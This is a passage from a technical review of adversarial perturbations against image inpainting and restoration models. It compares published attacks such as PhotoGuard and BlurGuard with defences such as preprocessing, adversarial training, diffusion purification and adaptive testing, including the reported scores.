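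Han and colleagues didn't attack BM3D or the diffusion model directly. BM3D's success is only weak evidence of robustness, because a perturbation designed for it might still make it fail. The diffusion model's failure is better evidence of weakness, since the best perturbation designed for that model would do at least as much damage as one designed for another method. However, Han and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size.

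The experiment can't show whether diffusion models are more or less exposed than the other two, because only i-RIM and ResUnet++ were each tested on a perturbation computed for that model. A direct attack on the diffusion model would take a lot of computation, because it would have to account for 2,000 evaluations of the model per scan.

*Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports that existing attacks succeed against latent diffusion models but fail against diffusion models that remove noise from the pixels directly. Latent models have an extra weak point, the encoder, which helps attacks disrupt Stable Diffusion's inpainter. A pixel-based diffusion inpainter might therefore resist better. But researchers developed the existing attacks for latent models, so a stronger attack designed for pixel-based ones might still succeed.

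### What can be ranked among inpainters

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked convolutional, transformer and diffusion inpainters under the same protocol. *Anti-Inpainting* and the main comparison by He and colleagues cover only Stable Diffusion. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* also covers FLUX, which is a transformer but still a diffusion model.

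*BlurGuard* (2025) tests the widest range of models. It computes perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applies them to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and SimSwap, a face-swapping network trained with an adversarial loss. It reports strong protection on all three, but SimSwap replaces a face instead of filling a hole. Every perturbation also came from the same source model, so the results show how well those perturbations transfer, but the worst case for each target model remains unknown.

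The published scores don't show which kind of inpainter is more exposed. With a budget of about 13/255, markpainting reduced the similarity between RN's fills and the clean ones to 13.1 decibels. With 12/255, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard reduced it to 13.2 and 12.8 decibels for Stable Diffusion. These scores are close, but random noise alone reduced the similarity to between 16 and 19 decibels for Stable Diffusion in several tests, while it left the fill of LaMa, a convolutional inpainter like RN, nearly unchanged. The holes also covered at most a fifth of the picture in the markpainting tests and usually most of it in the others.

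LaMa and MAT can't be ranked by how exposed they are. Chu and colleagues deliberately kept LaMa's altered faces plausible, so their results don't show how badly LaMa can fail.

Some of the oldest inpainting methods can be ranked by exposure without an experiment. Smoothing colours inwards from the edge of the hole can amount to taking a fixed average of known pixels, so an attacker can't change the result by more than the perturbation budget. Programs that copy matching patches have no such guarantee. When two patches match the surroundings almost equally well, a tiny change can make the program copy the other one, which might put a piece of pavement in a brick wall. The attacker can still only choose among patches already in the photograph, so they couldn't make the program add a face to a photograph of a blank wall.

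## What weakens the effect, and at what cost?

A restorer who suspects that someone has tampered with the street photograph can process it before inpainting or use a model trained to resist perturbations. Somebody editing a protected portrait without permission can do the same, so these measures also weaken the protection that the portrait's owner relies on. Most of these measures make the fill somewhat worse when the photograph is clean.

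### Processing the photograph first

In the earlier grey wall example, the neighbours of the missing pixel are a = 110 and b = 100, and the inpainter fills in 2a − b = 120. An attacker who raises a by 8 and lowers b by 8 changes the fill to 144. Suppose the restorer first replaces both neighbours with their average. The attacker's two changes cancel, so the average is 105 with or without the attack, and the fill is 2×105 − 105 = 105. The attack has no effect, but the fill is 15 too dark because averaging also removes the trend that the inpainter was supposed to continue.

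Khachaturov and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a real inpainter. They took their perturbed van Gogh painting, which makes CRFILL paint a removed watermark back in, and processed it in five ways before inpainting:

- JPEG compression, which rounds off fine detail
- low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail altogether
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings
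- a change of contrast
- a change of brightness

All five significantly weakened the attack, but their effects on the clean fill differed. Low-pass filtering made the fill less like the watermark but also much less like the clean fill.

Khachaturov and colleagues explain the results by frequency. A perturbation that has to be hard to see mostly alters fine detail, which compression and filtering remove. (The paper links sharp edges to low frequencies, but they depend on high ones, which is why a low-pass filter blurs them.) Frequency can't fully explain the results, because changing the brightness leaves fine detail in place. Brightening both neighbours equally would not protect the inpainter 2a−b, since the attack would still have its full effect of 24. But CRFILL's response to a pixel depends on the values of the others, so a perturbation computed for one brightness may work poorly at another.

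The test covers one picture, one network and a budget of 0.3, at which the perturbation is visible. Khachaturov and colleagues conclude that a person would have to choose the processing for each picture, which would make it hard to remove watermarks from many pictures. They did not test whether a program could make that choice.

In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues tried five defences developed for classifiers on their 16 networks, none of which does inpainting. Three defences process the input, by JPEG compression, random resizing or storing each colour with fewer bits. A fourth, self-ensemble, runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the picture and averages the results. The fifth is adversarial training. All five reduced the damage to some extent. JPEG compression reduced it most but also most lowered the quality of outputs on unattacked images. Self-ensemble preserved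 that quality best, followed by adversarial training. Even with JPEG compression, the attack changed the outputs more than the inputs.

Choi and colleagues point out that classifiers tolerate this kind of processing better than networks that enlarge images. A slightly compressed photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog", but the enlarging network also enlarges the compression damage. An inpainter might extend such damage into the hole.

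*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tests three kinds of processing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only on the image-variation model, which redraws the whole picture. The next table shows the results for the study's most damaging attack, which targets the U-Net's residual blocks. Lower FID means better image quality.

| Processing | CLIP score | PSNR against clean output | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
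| None | 29.89 | 11.82 | 206.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 33.84 | 12.20 | 181.0 |
| JPEG compression | 30.75 | 12.23 | 234.8 |
| Added random noise | 30.75 | 12.06 | 183.1 |
| No attack and no processing | 34.74 | – | 167.9 |

Resizing and padding restored about four fifths of the prompt match lost to the attack, while JPEG compression restored less than a fifth and made FID worse. Neither defence brought the outputs much closer to the clean ones. Resizing probably changes the output by itself, because with the weaker attack on the encoder it lowered the PSNR from 15.58 to 12.42 decibels, leaving the result further from the clean output than it was without the defence. Scores for unattacked pictures with the same processing would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the defence.

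An inpainting model might respond differently, because it receives the encoded photograph at every denoising step.

### Training on perturbed pictures

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the photograph. The network practises on perturbed pictures until perturbations affect it less. Agnihotri and colleagues tried it on the deblurring networks they had attacked. Their procedure repeats these steps:

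1. Take a batch of blurred photographs together with their sharp versions.
2. Leave half of the blurred photographs unchanged.
3. Perturb the other half with the fast gradient sign method, using a budget of 8/255 and the error against the sharp photographs as the loss.
4. Run the network on both halves and add up the errors against the sharp photographs.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total, then take the next batch and compute new perturbations for the updated network.

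With θ for the weights, u for a sharp photograph and E for the error, training solves

minimise over θ: Σ E(f_θ(x), u) + Σ E(f_θ(x+δ), u)

where the first sum covers the unchanged half and the second the perturbed half. The unchanged half is there to keep the network from specialising in perturbed pictures and forgetting how to restore ordinary ones. Step 3 requires an extra forward and backward pass for half of the pictures, so training takes roughly half as much computation again. A PGD attack with 20 steps would require far more.

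The table gives PSNR against the sharp photograph before and after this change in training. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: adversarial training | Attacked: ordinary training | Attacked: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 30.25 | 7.58 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 30.37 | 7.85 | 12.24 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 29.91 | 5.95 | 12.73 |

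Restormer improved the most on attacked photographs and lost the least quality on clean ones. Its typical error fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on attacked photographs and rose from 0.025 to 0.031 on clean ones. The other two networks lost more quality on clean photographs, and their typical error under attack was still about 0.24, which is enough to ruin a photograph.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer benefits from its larger size and its self-attention. The role of self-attention is doubtful, because both versions of their intermediate network lack Restormer's attention mechanism and still reached 20.15 and 21.84 decibels after adversarial training. However, one of them had barely deblurred clean photographs, and a network that changes its input very little is easily stable. Agnihotri and colleagues also acknowledge that their fixes left the pictures significantly blurry.

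Adversarial training protects Restormer less as the attack gets longer. The adversarially trained model scored 24.5 decibels after 5 PGD steps, 23.5 after 10 and 21.6 after 20. The score was still falling at 20 steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test adversarial training on an inpainter. A developer would adapt it by perturbing only the known region and measuring the error in the hole. The theorem about realistic restorers implies that if this training makes a deterministic inpainter stable, its fills must become less realistic, since pasting them into the photograph already makes them consistent. This fits a result from Ohayon and colleagues, whose deterministic inpainter produced visibly worse faces when trained with a penalty for sensitivity.

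### Resampling without aliases

Some of the damage may come from the way networks shrink and enlarge their internal maps. Suppose a perturbation alternates from pixel to pixel, +8, −8, +8, −8, and a network shrinks the picture by keeping every second value. Only the +8s remain. The fine pattern, which would have averaged to zero, has become a uniform shift that later layers process as a real change in brightness. Engineers call such false patterns aliases. The standard remedy is to remove detail too fine for the smaller grid before shrinking the picture.

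Agnihotri and colleagues had suspected that aliasing caused the grids in NAFNet's attacked outputs. *Beware of Aliases* modifies Restormer to reduce aliasing. The modified network, BOA-Restormer, does part of its shrinking and enlarging on frequencies instead of pixels, which gives it alias-free paths from input to output. The other part preserves the fine detail needed for sharp restoration. The paper reports better robustness and slightly lower quality on unattacked images, for restoration tasks other than inpainting.

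Filtering out high frequencies would be harder with an inpainter, because blanking the hole creates a sharp artificial edge. Removing that edge's high frequencies leaves ripples in the surrounding pixels. A narrow repair depends most on those pixels, so a developer would have to exclude the blanked area from the filtering.

### Purification followed by fine-tuning

Purification uses a generative model to replace a suspicious photograph with a similar one that lacks the perturbation. The usual method adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noisy photograph is

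a·(x+δ) + b·n

where n is random noise and a and b set the mixture. Take a as 0.95 and b as 0.31, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 then contributes at most 0.06 to a value, while the noise typically contributes 0.31, about five times as much. The diffusion model can hardly detect the perturbation under this noise and so produces nearly the same picture as it would without the attack. More noise hides stronger perturbations but also destroys more real detail, which the model must then invent.

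*Enhancing Robustness in UDC Image Restoration Through Adversarial Purification and Fine-Tuning* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests a purifier on simulated photographs from cameras under a phone's display. The display causes flare, blur and false colours, which a restoration network removes. Before restoration, the purifier adds about 100 steps of noise to the photograph and then removes it.

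Purification causes a problem even without an attack. The diffusion model learned from high-quality pictures, so it also removes some of the flare and blur, and the restoration network then receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Dong and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network on purified pictures. They don't need to compute attacks for this, because clean and perturbed pictures should look alike after purification.

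The table shows the PSNR for DISCNet, the network with the best clean results. One PGD attack maximises pixel error and the other maximises LPIPS.

| Defence | Clean | Attack on pixel error | Attack on LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.24 | 30.17 | 29.87 |
| Adversarial training | 34.08 | 30.18 | 29.38 |
| Purification | 32.77 | 31.25 | 31.29 |
| Purification and fine-tuning | 34.94 | 32.17 | 32.49 |

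Purification alone lowered PSNR on clean images by 2.5 decibels. Fine-tuning recovered almost all of that loss and also raised the scores under attack. Adversarial training lowered PSNR on clean images by more than a decibel and did not raise it under attack, whereas it had a large effect on Restormer.

The PGD attacks were probably far from the worst case. SimBA, which changes pixels by trial and error using only the network's output, reduced undefended DISCNet to 20.58 decibels. An attacker with full access to the network should be able to do at least as well, unless the two attacks had very different budgets. The gain of two to three decibels is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a strong attack. Dong and colleagues also note that the many diffusion steps make the defence too slow for real-time use.

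They did not test the combination of purification and fine-tuning on an inpainter. BlurGuard's tests include purifying a photograph before inpainting, but without fine-tuning the inpainter to match.

### Perturbations that survive processing

An owner wants a perturbation that still works after an editor has processed the picture. In the grey wall example, the owner could raise both neighbours by 8. Without processing, the fill then rises from 120 to only 128, a third of the shift that opposite changes would cause. But averaging no longer cancels the changes, because it gives 113 for both pixels instead of 105, and the fill is still 8 higher than it would be on the averaged unperturbed wall.

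*BlurGuard* applies this idea to whole photographs. Its starting point is that earlier perturbations are inconspicuous to people but stand out in the frequency spectrum, because they contain more fine detail than natural pictures do. A segmentation program first divides the photograph into regions such as face, hair and background. BlurGuard then blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region:

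perturbed photograph = x + Σ_k R_k⊙blur(δ, σ_k)

where R_k is 1 inside region k and 0 elsewhere, and σ_k sets the strength of the blur there.

The method first sets the blur strengths to minimise the largest gap in any frequency band between the spectra of the perturbed and original photographs. It then fixes the blur and optimises δ with PhotoGuard's encoder loss, plus a penalty for any remaining gap. The blur can be weaker in heavily textured regions because they can hide more fine detail than smooth ones.

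The inpainting test used face portraits, with a perturbation that covered only the face and had a budget of 16/255. The researchers applied seven kinds of processing to each protected picture, from JPEG compression to diffusion-based purification, and counted the result from whichever kind weakened the protection most. The table first compares the protected picture with the original, then compares an edit of the protected picture after processing with an edit of the original.

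| Perturbation | Visibility: LPIPS | Visibility: SSIM | Edit after processing: FID | Edit after processing: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.10 | 0.91 | 131.93 | 0.34 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.09 | 0.94 | 123.32 | 0.32 |
| BlurGuard | 0.11 | 0.97 | 162.92 | 0.45 |

BlurGuard changed the edits most by both measures. Its perturbation was slightly more visible than PhotoGuard's by LPIPS but less visible by SSIM. The edits had similar PSNR values, at 29.0 decibels for BlurGuard and 29.5 for PhotoGuard. As in the DDD experiments, these values are oddly high for edits that differ so much by LPIPS.

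Processing also alters unprotected pictures, so part of the difference in every row comes from the processing. Editing unprotected pictures after the same processing would show how much protection survived. These measures also count it as a success for the owner when the forgery changes but is still convincing.

Perturbations already protect less well against masks that were not used to compute them, but BlurGuard still led on InpaintGuardBench with these new masks. Its FID after processing fell from 140.8 with the original masks to 90.3 with the new ones, and PhotoGuard's fell from 103.8 to 67.1.

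The paper's most striking claim is about image variation, not inpainting. Measured by FID, BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect after processing, while PhotoGuard kept 45.6%. But BlurGuard's effect was much weaker to begin with, as in the grey wall example. Processing lowered its FID from 116.2 to 107.9, and PhotoGuard's from 202.0 to 92.2. PhotoGuard would therefore have protected a picture better against editors who didn't process it first.

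On the same task, using one blur strength for the whole picture lowered BlurGuard's FID after processing from 107.9 to 96.6. Dropping the spectrum penalty raised FID to 114.0, but SSIM between the protected picture and the original fell from 0.93 to 0.69. The penalty therefore mainly makes the perturbation less visible, though it also weakens it slightly. BlurGuard took 31 seconds to compute a perturbation on an A100 graphics card, compared with 9 for PhotoGuard.

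Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that ordinary image-to-image models removed several kinds of protective perturbation in eight case studies. None of the case studies included inpainting.

### Testing a defence against an attack designed for it

In the grey wall example, averaging the neighbours seemed to defeat the attack because the attacker had computed the perturbation for an inpainter without averaging. An attacker who knows about the averaging can raise both neighbours and still shift the fill by 8. Averaging therefore reduces the worst-case shift from 24 to 8, but a test using only the old perturbation would misleadingly show a shift of zero.

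With P for the processing, a proper test solves

maximise ‖m⊙( f(P(x+δ)⊙(1−m), m) − f(P(x)⊙(1−m), m) )‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the same untargeted problem as before, except that every forward pass includes the defence. If the processing is random, as resizing often is, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. DiffusionGuard does the same with masks.

JPEG compression needs more care to test because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD would find no direction to move and the defence would look perfect. The tester can avoid this by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Testing diffusion-based purification runs into the same memory problem as attacking a full diffusion inpainter. BlurGuard cites later studies that found purification often inadequate as a defence against adversarial attacks.

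A filter that removes fine detail leaves coarse perturbations untouched. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues restricted their attack to either the lowest or the highest quarter of the frequency range in each direction. The deblurring network was more vulnerable to the low-frequency attack, and the super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high-frequency one. The low-frequency attack also damaged super-resolution outputs, but it left visible marks on the inputs. It is unclear how an inpainter would respond, since it has to continue both broad shapes and fine texture.

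Researchers tested adversarial training and BOA-Restormer with attacks computed directly on the modified networks. The processing tests on markpainting and Stable Diffusion used perturbations computed without the processing. Dong and colleagues do not state whether they computed their attacks through the purifier.

Those weaker tests give a restorer little assurance, because an attacker who learns which defence the restorer uses can compute a new perturbation for it. They are more realistic for an owner, who has to publish the protected portrait before the editor chooses how to process it. BlurGuard's test allows for this by counting the most effective of seven kinds of processing for each picture, but an editor can also use other kinds, including ones developed after the owner publishes the portrait.
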